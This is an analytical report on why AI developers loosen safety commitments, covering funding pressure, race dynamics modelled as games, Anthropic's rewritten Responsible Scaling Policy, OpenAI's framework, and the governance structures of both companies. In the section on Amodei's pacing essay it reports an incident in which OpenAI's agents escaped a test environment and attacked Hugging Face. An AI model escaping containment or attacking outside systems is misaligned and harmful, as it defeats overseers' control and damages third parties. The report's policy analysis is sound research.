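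The claim about cost is well supported. OpenAI raised roughly $135 million in donations in its early years, about 0.2% of what Anthropic owes its suppliers in the next 12 months. But customers have also become a major source of money for developers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on computing, only $2.4 billion of it to serve customers. A developer that can pay for its research from sales needs less money from investors, though it may have to please its customers more.

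Whether funders insist on maximum profit is less clear. Buyers in Anthropic's IPO paid more than the company first asked, for shares that gave them almost no say in its decisions. The company's legal purpose includes the long-term benefit of humanity, and its chief executive had just called for slower progress. Foundation-owned companies, which are common in several European countries, have also been fairly successful commercially, according to the studies the Harvard chapter reviews. But few of them have had to raise hundreds of billions of dollars. And if investors shared Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic is downplaying what it would sacrifice for safety, they may have bought the shares because they didn't expect the mission to cost them anything.

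The argument also does not show that developers need the highest possible return rather than just a good one. Suppose investors will fund any developer that offers an expected return of at least 15% a year. A developer that could earn 25% by ignoring safety, or 20% with careful testing, will get the money either way. Its goals can affect its conduct as long as the return stays at or above 15%. If rivals' offers push the minimum up to 22%, the developer could not test carefully and still get funded. A developer's freedom to act on its goals therefore depends on how scarce money is and how hard rivals are competing, and it can change within a year.

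If this weaker version is right, drift should be worst when a developer is short of funds. OpenAI's memo of December 2026 fits, since it came while the company was struggling to fill a funding round. Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy fits badly, because investors were eager to buy into the company in early 2026 and its valuation was rising fast. Anthropic may have been preparing for large future bills, or it may have changed its policy for reasons unrelated to investors, such as its rivals' progress or a belief that the old rules didn't work.

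### Evidence from other industries

Economists have studied the effects of ownership in industries with enough companies for a statistical test. The main difficulty is that companies don't go public or change owners at random, so a company that lists its shares may have been about to change its behavior anyway.

In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein compared American companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Companies sometimes withdraw because their prospects are poor, which would bias the comparison, so he used movements of the Nasdaq index in the two months after filing. A falling market leads some companies to cancel their IPO but has little to do with how inventive a company will be years later. He found that going public reduced the quality of companies' own inventions by about 40%, as measured by how often later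 patents cited theirs. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The listed companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying inventions from others.

Of Bernstein's findings, the departures are the most likely to apply to AI developers, since employees of a newly listed company can sell their shares and leave. Anthropic could lose researchers who joined because of its mission and who defend it internally. The six-month horizon in Brockman's memo is also consistent with a shift away from ambitious research. But Bernstein's companies were much smaller, and he studied IPO filings from before 2004. He also measured inventiveness rather than honesty about goals, and a developer could publish less original research while keeping every safety commitment.

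*Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examined nursing homes bought by private-equity firms, which typically buy companies with borrowed money and aim to sell them within several years. Sicker patients might be more likely to enter such homes, so the study relied on how far patients lived from them. Because people usually choose a nearby home, living close to one owned by a private-equity firm makes a patient more likely to go there, but it should not otherwise affect their chance of survival. Among short-stay patients covered by Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, private-equity ownership raised deaths within 90 days by about 10%. The paper estimated 20,150 additional deaths over 12 years. The homes also employed fewer nursing staff, while the cost to taxpayers per patient rose by 11%.

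Private-equity ownership made nursing-home care worse in a way that patients could not easily detect, and the owners profited. AI safety has the same weakness, since hardly any customers can check how carefully a developer tested a model. But private-equity firms take full control of a home and usually make it take on a lot of debt, whereas the investors in Anthropic and OpenAI hold minority stakes. The nursing-home results are therefore a better guide to what would happen if an outside owner took over a developer than to what a minority investor can achieve. Anthropic's situation seems more similar in its combination of heavy fixed payments and pressure for quick revenue, because its leases must be paid on schedule just as a nursing home's loans must.

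An unsafe AI model, like pollution, may harm people who are neither customers nor patients, so evidence on pollution is relevant too. Shive and Forster (2020), in *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms*, compared the greenhouse gas emissions of American companies from 2007 to 2016. Independent private companies polluted less, and were less likely to receive environmental penalties, than similar listed ones. Private companies backed by investment firms were no cleaner than listed companies. The study controls for industry, location and other differences but has no natural experiment like Bernstein's, so the difference could arise because owners who care about pollution prefer to stay private. The results suggest that staying private protects a company's social aims only if its owners are not investing for the return. OpenAI and Anthropic took money from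 investors seeking a return long before either planned an IPO.

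## How competition between developers weakens safety commitments

A developer with plenty of cash and patient investors may still loosen its safety promises if it fears that a rival will overtake it. This pressure, known as race dynamics, could affect even two developers that sincerely want to be careful.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers have finished models of similar ability, and each must decide whether to test its model fully or release it early. The illustrative numbers below represent how much each outcome is worth to a developer, counting sales, reputation and anything else it cares about.

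| | Rival tests fully | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests fully | 10 each | 4 for the developer, 14 for the rival |
| Developer releases early | 14 for the developer, 4 for the rival | 7 each |

If its rival tests, a developer gets 14 by releasing early and 10 by testing. If the rival releases early, the developer gets 7 by also releasing early and 4 by testing. Releasing early is better either way, so both developers do it and get 7, although each would have had 10 if both had tested. An agreement to test doesn't solve the problem by itself, because each developer would gain by breaking it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

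If releasing early costs a developer more than 4, testing becomes the better choice whatever its rival does. With a cost of 5, early release is worth 9 against a rival that tests and 2 against one that doesn't, which is less than testing is worth in either case. With a cost between 3 and 4, early release is still better against a rival that tests, but not against one that doesn't. The cost could be a fine, a lawsuit or lost customers, and it only has to be high enough on average. A fine of 50 is enough if a regulator catches one early release in ten, but not if it catches one in twenty.

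Developers also face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each keeps testing until the other releases early, after which neither ever tests again. A developer that releases early then gains 4 once and loses 3 in every later round. Testing is worthwhile if a developer values each round at least 4/7 (about 57%) as much as the one before it, so two patient developers could keep testing without a regulator. But each would have to see whether the other had tested, and developers keep most of their test records private. They would also have to expect later rounds to matter enough, which a developer may doubt if it thinks AI will soon speed up its own improvement and make today's lead permanent.

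Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled that kind of decisive race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing.

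When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead and on the enmity between the teams. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. The other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which gives it a slightly less than 30% chance of a safe victory. If enmity is 0.5, a team values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, so letting the leader win is worth 0.3 (0.6 times 0.5) and the other team gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose a higher safety level, overtaking would be worthwhile. In general, the highest safety level that gives the rival no reason to overtake is the lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, the same lead allows a safety level of only 0.3.

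Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can each raise the danger, especially when taking risks helps a team more than skill does. The danger also rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that can see how far behind it is can work out how much safety it must give up to win. These results come from a mathematical model, so they show what would follow if safety always slowed teams down and the first to finish took everything. Real developers have shared the lead for years, so a repeated game better describes what has happened so far.

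The two-developer game also leaves out everyone except the developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) identifies market failures that affect the public, including the pressure rapid development puts on developers to choose speed over managing risk, and their incentive to withhold important information. It doesn't measure how much riskier competition has made any particular release. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their dangers emerges slowly. This makes a race harder to stop, because a developer that holds a model back usually can't prove to its rivals or its own staff that the delay prevented anything.

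### When competition makes products safer

Most people use AI partly through products that other companies build on a developer's model, and competition among those companies can have the opposite effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market with one model maker and several firms that use its model. In one example, a travel agency's reputation suffers if its AI chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. Both the agency and the maker can reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training. The maker's training helps every agency, but it fits each agency's needs less well than training on the agency's own data.

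In the model, the maker first decides how much to spend on safety and then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm has a target level of safety, which depends on how much accidents cost it, and pays for whatever the maker has not provided. If the maker does more, the firms do less, but the total level of safety never falls. If enough firms buy, the maker may do so much that the firms do nothing.

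The maker may still do too little safety work, because it receives only the share of the benefit that it can win in negotiations over fees. For example, under Tsoy's formulas, if firms pay a flat subscription, the maker captures half the benefit, and quadrupling its safety data only doubles the data's usefulness to the firms, then the maker collects about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the whole industry. Firms that were also doing safety work make up the difference at greater expense, while firms that were relying entirely on the maker can end up with less safe products. The firms would be willing to pay for more safety as a group, but each negotiates its fees separately.

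Competition makes each firm spend more on safety than the firms would choose jointly, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. Under Tsoy's formulas, when five firms sell fairly similar products, each firm's target can be about 50% above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. But competition also reduces profits, and every extra firm lowers what each can afford to spend.

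Tsoy found that a minimum safety standard for either the underlying AI model or the products built on it never reduces total safety, and raises it if the standard is strict enough. If the standard is too strict, firms may stop using AI or the model's developer may leave the market. Fines for accidents also improve safety but reduce profits, while subsidies raise both at public expense. Using an earlier economic model, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari had suggested that weak regulation could make AI less safe. Tsoy did not find this effect and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

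Tsoy's main analysis has only one model maker, so it can't describe a race between developers. It also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful. The result depends on accidents hurting the firm that sold the product. Similarly, the two-developer game changes when early release lowers the developer's payoff by more than 4. If most of the harm falls on third parties, a firm has much less to gain from preventing it.

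### Anthropic's rewritten pledge

The most disputed example of a developer weakening a safety commitment because of competition is Anthropic's rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In versions published from September 2023 onwards, the company promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The promise mostly applied regardless of what rivals did, but a footnote in the October 2024 version said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic withdrew the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

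Anthropic justified the change by citing a collective action problem, in which each party does what makes sense for itself and everyone ends up worse off. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful ones "would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made the same argument in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen.

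Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic thinks every developer should make a strong argument that even groups backed by powerful states could not steal the model or use it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to carry out ambitious security research, keep records of all critical development work and publish reports on the risks, but it does not promise to meet the standard it recommends for the industry.

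Anthropic still promises, in an appendix on competitors, to delay models in some circumstances. In version 3.0, the first two promises apply to "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Anthropic kept such an appendix in version 3.1 in April.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
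| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can contain catastrophic risk | Match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Anthropic has no clear lead, and at least one competitor has weak or unknown protections | No promise to delay |

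The last row is not in Anthropic's table but follows from the other three. It describes the situation in which competition puts the most pressure on a developer. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a team with a large lead can be safe without losing the race, so Anthropic has promised to delay alone only when delay would set it back least. The promise to match careful rivals is more useful, because a developer that will test if the others do can help to keep everyone testing in the repeated game. But Anthropic needs strong evidence about all its competitors, so a single careless or secretive one releases it from the promise.

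Anthropic also committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it defends a decision mainly by arguing that rivals' models pose similar dangers, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. It also publishes safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". One was to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards against biological and chemical weapons than the outside participants in its bug bounty programme. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reported meeting this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, but the goal was more specific than those most developers set themselves.

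The critics mostly object to the loss of the old pledge. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that all the leading developers "succumb to the incentives" but that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety. He also blamed the companies for the race, arguing that they could have prevented it by pushing governments to turn voluntary commitments into law. This criticism fits Anthropic less well than some of its rivals, since Dario Amodei had been asking for regulation since 2023.

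### Drift or a reasoned revision

An Anthropic board member defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he expected to beg for release when he heard the Sirens. A promise to pause likewise matters most when competitors don't pause, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for dropping the promise. The 2024 footnote had already allowed an exception in much the same situation, and the new policy extended it.

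Anthropic also already knew about the danger from competition. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, including Amodei, warned that developers have an incentive to build larger models quickly because they can predict that these models will be better overall, even though they can't predict exactly what the models will be able to do. Anthropic made its pledge a year later, when it already had well-funded rivals.

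Anthropic may have expected other developers to make similar promises or governments to require them, but by 2026 too few had. Its models were also approaching the levels at which the old rules could have forced it to stop. The lack of similar promises is a good reason to revise a policy, but the approaching limits are a reason to suspect the revision, because the company now had more to lose by keeping its promise. Anthropic published its argument and openly acknowledged changing the rule, so this weakening was better explained than most of those Zhu counted.

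The rewrite was drift, by the definition used here, if it moved Anthropic away from its stated goal of benefiting humanity in the long term. That depends on whether Kaplan is right that a lone pause would help nobody. Pausing removes one dangerous model for a while and may give regulators and rivals a reason to act, but it also gives rivals time to catch up. Nobody can settle this from the text of a policy. The commitment clearly became weaker, though, and race dynamics explain that better than investor pressure does, because Anthropic's revised promises depend on what competitors do. However, its stated reason doesn't prove its motive, since a company would rather blame its rivals than its need for revenue.

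OpenAI had introduced a similar condition ten months earlier, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets safety requirements for its models. Under the framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with comparably dangerous abilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival.

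OpenAI's rule on responding to rivals is firmer than Anthropic's. OpenAI keeps its safeguards by default and allows an exception after a rival has released something dangerous, while Anthropic treats delay as the exception and can rely on a forecast of what rivals will do. This doesn't make OpenAI's framework stricter overall, because the 2025 analysis of its wording found that it leaves a lot to the company's discretion elsewhere.

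OpenAI's clause still lets the least careful competitor influence OpenAI's standards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 40%. If OpenAI can argue that determined attackers would simply use the rival's model, it could lower its figure to anything above 40%. The more developers there are at the frontier, the more likely it is that one of them will have weak safeguards. OpenAI, like Anthropic, has given reasons for its exception, and the conditions attached would prevent it from quietly lowering its protections. The exception is still drift in wording, because it makes a firm requirement depend on what other developers do.

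### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained that other companies can copy Anthropic's published safety methods, and that good practices attract talented staff, which pushes rivals to adopt them. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies nearly always become more interested after a few candidates do.

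In the two-developer game, a careless developer that would lose recruits and customers worth more than 4 does better by testing, even if no law penalizes early release. Safety can sometimes attract customers too. Axios reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts after the company refused some military uses of its models. But this only works for visible practices. Recruits can ask about a published policy, but they can't know how thoroughly a rival tested its last model.

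The evidence that rivals copy Anthropic is mixed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both wrote safety frameworks that resemble the Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach (2026) thinks the resemblance may partly be due to large developers facing similar pressure from regulators. He also expects rivals to become less willing to copy Anthropic as it takes more of their business. Weaker rules may spread as well. OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases came six months after Anthropic's 2024 footnote, although nobody has shown that OpenAI was copying Anthropic.

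Amodei accepts that there is a "real tension" in the strategy, because Anthropic has more influence when it leads but its lead also speeds up the field. Suppose the first developer to build a very powerful AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, or 10% if it is careful. If a careful developer has a 40% chance of being first, the overall risk is 16%, compared with 20% if it stays out. But if its presence makes everyone hurry and adds 5 percentage points to every developer's risk, the total rises to 21%, which is worse than staying out. In this example, the strategy reduces risk only if the risk added by haste, minus any reduction from rivals copying good practices, is less than 4 percentage points.

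Nobody has measured how much a leading developer influences its rivals or how much it speeds up the race. Mowshowitz, who thinks the best current safety practices are still far from adequate, believes the influence isn't worth the added speed. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* also points to Amodei's admission that a company can influence rivals without leading. If so, Anthropic could have some of that influence while doing less to speed up the race.

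### Amodei's call for a shared pace

In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down and warned that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom". He was responding partly to AI systems' growing role in improving other AI systems, and partly to an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

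Amodei proposed that companies first give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Democratic governments and the industry would then control the pace of development together, and the United States would seek an agreement on AI safety with China. The evaluators would address one weakness of the repeated game by letting developers find out whether their rivals were really testing. Amodei preferred regulation to a voluntary agreement because it would also cover companies that didn't want to cooperate. In the game, regulation would provide the penalty of more than 4.

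Other developers responded quickly, but mostly to the easiest step. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would accept similar evaluators, while Elon Musk wrote only that "Dario is right", without endorsing any particular policy. Altman's promise is one of the clearer cases of a rival matching Anthropic.

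At the end of November, Anthropic went further on its own. It postponed training its next model by six weeks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, and began moving more than 100 people to security, monitoring and alignment (making models behave as intended). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of some advanced models until it could better detect and prevent misuse. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic said it might extend the training delay in January.

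A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from Anthropic's registration statement that the company would not slow down alone. The delay also fits badly with Kaplan's argument that stopping alone helps nobody, although six weeks is much shorter than the open-ended pause the old policy could have required. Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development entirely is neither possible nor desirable. Competition may have been weaker than usual, because OpenAI had paused some of its own training after the July incident. If race dynamics were as strong as the simple game implies, Anthropic would have used OpenAI's pause to get further ahead. Its behaviour looks more like the repeated game, in which a developer can hold back when it sees its main rival doing the same.

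Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. The difference suggests how much competition still limits what one company will do alone.

*AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that US courts could treat an agreement between companies to slow down as a deal between competitors to restrict output. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, may prohibit such a deal. Existing exemptions for joint research would protect it only partly. Companies may therefore need government involvement or a new law to do together what Amodei proposes.

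Some critics think the companies should not get such an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would protect Anthropic from start-ups and possibly from openly published models. It adds that Anthropic is paying Accenture, one of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and objects to the industry regulating itself. All of these criticisms could be right even if Amodei is sincere, because a rule can both reduce danger and protect the companies that proposed it.

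### Too little competition or too much

The critics' worries about a cartel recall Doctorow's theory that platforms get worse when they no longer fear losing customers. He would block mergers, limit the power of large companies and make it easier for users to switch. In the race dynamics account, which is almost the opposite, developers make careless decisions because they fear losing customers or a technical lead. The remedies are agreements to slow down and perhaps fewer developers at the frontier. An antitrust authority that followed Doctorow would try to stop some of the agreements that Amodei wants.

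Both accounts can hold at once because competition affects different promises differently. It works best on things that customers notice and care about.

| Promise | Who suffers if the developer breaks it | Likely effect of stronger competition |
|---|---|---|
| Keep advertising out of answers | Users, who can leave if they notice | Helps the developer's promise survive |
| Prevent errors in products built on the model | The firms selling those products, and their customers | Mostly helps, as in Tsoy's model |
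| Test fully for misuse before release | Mostly outsiders, perhaps much later | Weakens the promise |
| Pause when a model becomes too dangerous | Potentially everyone | Weakens the promise |

Both accounts also fit the same company at the same time. When OpenAI gave itself permission to lower its safeguards in response to rivals, it faced the same competition that may have kept it cautious about advertising. If one developer won, the effects would probably reverse. It would have time for more safety testing because nobody would be close behind, but its users would have nowhere else to go, and Doctorow would expect it to start taking more from them. Whether it used its lead for safety work would depend on its goals, because competition would no longer force the choice.

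The remedies conflict most over how many companies should build the most advanced models. Another strong developer gives customers more choice but also adds a competitor to the race. Openly published models raise a similar problem. They let people leave a company that treats them badly, but the original developer can't withdraw them if they turn out to be dangerous.

A legal minimum for safety avoids part of this conflict. If every developer had to complete the same tests, or wait the same number of days before using a new model in its research, companies could still compete on price, quality and privacy. Tsoy's results support the general idea, at least for ordinary accidents. But if Doctorow is right about the lobbying power of a few large companies, the developers with the most to gain may write the rules.

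Complying with safety rules also takes a larger share of smaller developers' revenue. Tests costing $50 million a year would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million. Anthropic says in its policy that regulators should spare smaller developers unnecessary work. Applying the rules only to the most capable models would help most start-ups, but not one about to catch up with the leaders, which is the kind of competitor that customers of a worsening platform would need most.

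## Why legal and governance structures may fail to hold a mission

OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders expected commercial pressure and tried to protect their companies from it with legal documents. Some critics think drift happened because those documents were too weak. They argue that a developer abandons its stated goals when nobody has both the power to stop it and a reason to use that power, and that a better legal structure would give someone both. If they are right, better legal structures could prevent much of the drift without changing the market.

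### Who can enforce a purpose

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. It can own a business and appoint that business's directors, but it can't pay out profits to insiders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that if a nonprofit's directors betray that purpose, usually only another director or the state's attorney general can sue. Staff, donors and the public generally can't, although Elon Musk, an early funder, sued OpenAI in 2024 for allegedly betraying its mission.

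The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' interests with its stated purpose. Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, shareholders can sue over this balance if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough to sue.

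Such a suit would be hard to win. Courts rarely second-guess directors who decide carefully and have no conflict of interest, a principle called the business judgment rule. It protects directors whether they put safety or profit first. The Harvard Law Review chapter notes that some scholars consider the form almost redundant because directors of ordinary companies already have nearly as much freedom.

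A purpose trust holds property for an aim instead of for named people. It has no beneficiaries to enforce it, so its creator must choose someone who can. Anthropic's legal advisers say that the company can sue its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The chapter describes this as curious, because shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money but are unlikely to sue trustees who allow a profitable but dangerous strategy.

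| Legal form | What it can do for a mission | Who can sue over the purpose | Who cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit parent | Control the business and replace its directors | Its directors and the state attorney general | The public, staff and usually donors |
| Public benefit corporation | Protect directors who put the purpose ahead of profit | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Everyone else, including the people the company affects |
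| Purpose trust | Hold shares or votes for the sake of an aim | Whoever the trust agreement names | Everyone else |

Only the attorney general has the job of acting for the public, and that job covers charities. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could therefore negotiate over OpenAI's restructuring, but no official had a comparable say over how Anthropic divided its votes.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

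On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They needed nobody's permission because the nonprofit had no shareholders and Microsoft, despite having invested billions of dollars in the business, had no seat on its board.

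Three days later Microsoft announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest, would lead a new research group there. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them. By 22 November the board had agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined.

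The dispute was more complicated than a contest between safety and profit. A former director quoted in the Harvard chapter said the board had acted to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". But WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the events for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their authority. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed the evidence.

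The chapter attributes the failure mainly to the power of staff and Microsoft, and says the nonprofit form may have made matters worse. Directors with no shareholders, no duty to raise profits and little contact with daily work may have misjudged how strongly staff and Microsoft would react. But it argues that a public benefit corporation would probably have fared no better.

Sutskever's role weakens the point about distance, because he was a co-founder who worked at OpenAI every day. He voted for the dismissal and changed his mind within three days, so he seems to have misjudged the reaction too.

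### Bad design or market power

The 2023 reversal could mean that OpenAI's structure was badly designed, or that no structure could have withstood so much market power. An illustrative calculation shows how these explanations are connected. Suppose the directors judge that OpenAI is worth 10 to the mission under Altman, 12 under a better chief executive if the staff stay, and 1 if most of them leave. Dismissing him is then worthwhile only if the staff are more than about 82% likely to stay.

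Microsoft's offer changed the last of these numbers. If OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued similar work at a company not controlled by a nonprofit. If the directors thought this would set the mission back and valued it at minus 5, they would have needed an 88% chance that the staff would stay. If the staff had been unable to leave together, a weakened OpenAI might still have been worth 6, and a 67% chance would have been enough.

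OpenAI could have improved the odds that its board's 2023 decision to fire Sam Altman would hold. It could have asked Microsoft to promise not to recruit its staff during a dispute, or arranged for a second company to supply computing power. It could also have replaced the three directors who left earlier that year, since a decision by seven of nine directors would have been harder to dismiss as a small group's mistake. The board also failed to give the staff a convincing explanation, which required no legal power.

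But some of these protections would have been hard to get. OpenAI needed billions of dollars from Microsoft, so it was in a poor position to demand promises in return, and California law makes most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor unenforceable. Bad design left the board exposed, but market power limited how much protection a better design could have secured. The board legally controlled the company's offices and contracts, but most of the company's value lay in employees who could leave and machines that belonged to Microsoft.

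### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI's next structure came out of negotiations with public officials. It first planned to make the business independent of the nonprofit. In April 2025 a group that included former employees and law professors wrote to the attorneys general of Delaware and California to object. The group had no right to sue, so it could only ask the attorneys general to intervene. OpenAI gave up that part of the plan in May. On 28 October it completed a restructuring that turned the business into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. Both attorneys general agreed not to oppose it.

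Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published the conditions in her statement on the deal.

| Condition | How it protects the mission | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The Foundation keeps control with about 26% of the stock | The same people can sit on both boards |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | Shareholders' profits can't outweigh safety, as they can in an ordinary public benefit corporation | The directors have to recognise that a decision concerns safety |
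| The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt a model's release | It can act even if the company's own rules would allow the release | It depends on the company for information |
| The committee's chair attends the company's board meetings but is not a member | The chair sees what the directors see | The chair has no vote there |
| Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including that chair, must not sit on the company's board | Somebody on the Foundation's board is independent of the company | The others can outvote them |
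| OpenAI gives the attorney general advance notice of major governance changes | Officials have time to object | Notice is not a veto |

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reached a separate agreement with OpenAI along similar lines.

On paper, the rule about considering only the mission is stronger than anything in Delaware's general law on public benefit corporations, but its effect depends on the two boards. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The Foundation could remove the company's directors if they neglected safety, but most of the voters would be those same directors. The attorneys general are a more independent check, though they are elected officials with many other duties and limited expertise in AI.

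The nonprofit's financial claim also changed. It had been entitled to everything above the cap on investors' returns, but the Foundation now owns ordinary shares, plus a right to more if OpenAI's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. If the caps had added up to $1 trillion, for example, and the company were worth $500 billion, the old arrangement would have given the nonprofit nothing, while a 26% stake would give it $130 billion. At $10 trillion, the old arrangement would have given it $9 trillion, against about $2.6 trillion from the 26% stake, not counting the extra shares. The two arrangements give it the same amount when the company is worth about $1.35 trillion.

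The restructuring thus made the nonprofit better off unless OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable. But the cap was meant for that case, so that if one company captured a large part of the gains from AI, it would share them with everyone. OpenAI had also promised that licences for artificial general intelligence would benefit the nonprofit and humanity instead of investors. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft received rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after OpenAI achieves artificial general intelligence. The new structure therefore kept the nonprofit in legal control but gave up much of what OpenAI had promised to do with the money.

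### Anthropic's five classes of share

In the registration statement it filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed how it would divide control after going public. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the five classes of share Anthropic created.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
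| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, through a single share | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors, through a single share | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

Anthropic justified the founders' share by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also warned investors that its decisions might conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term.

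The trust chooses four directors, and the founders can decide who fills the other three seats and the result of most other shareholder votes. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can direct its share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Each founder also owns Class A shares that carry about 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Counting those shares, the seven cast about 61% of the votes if they all agree.

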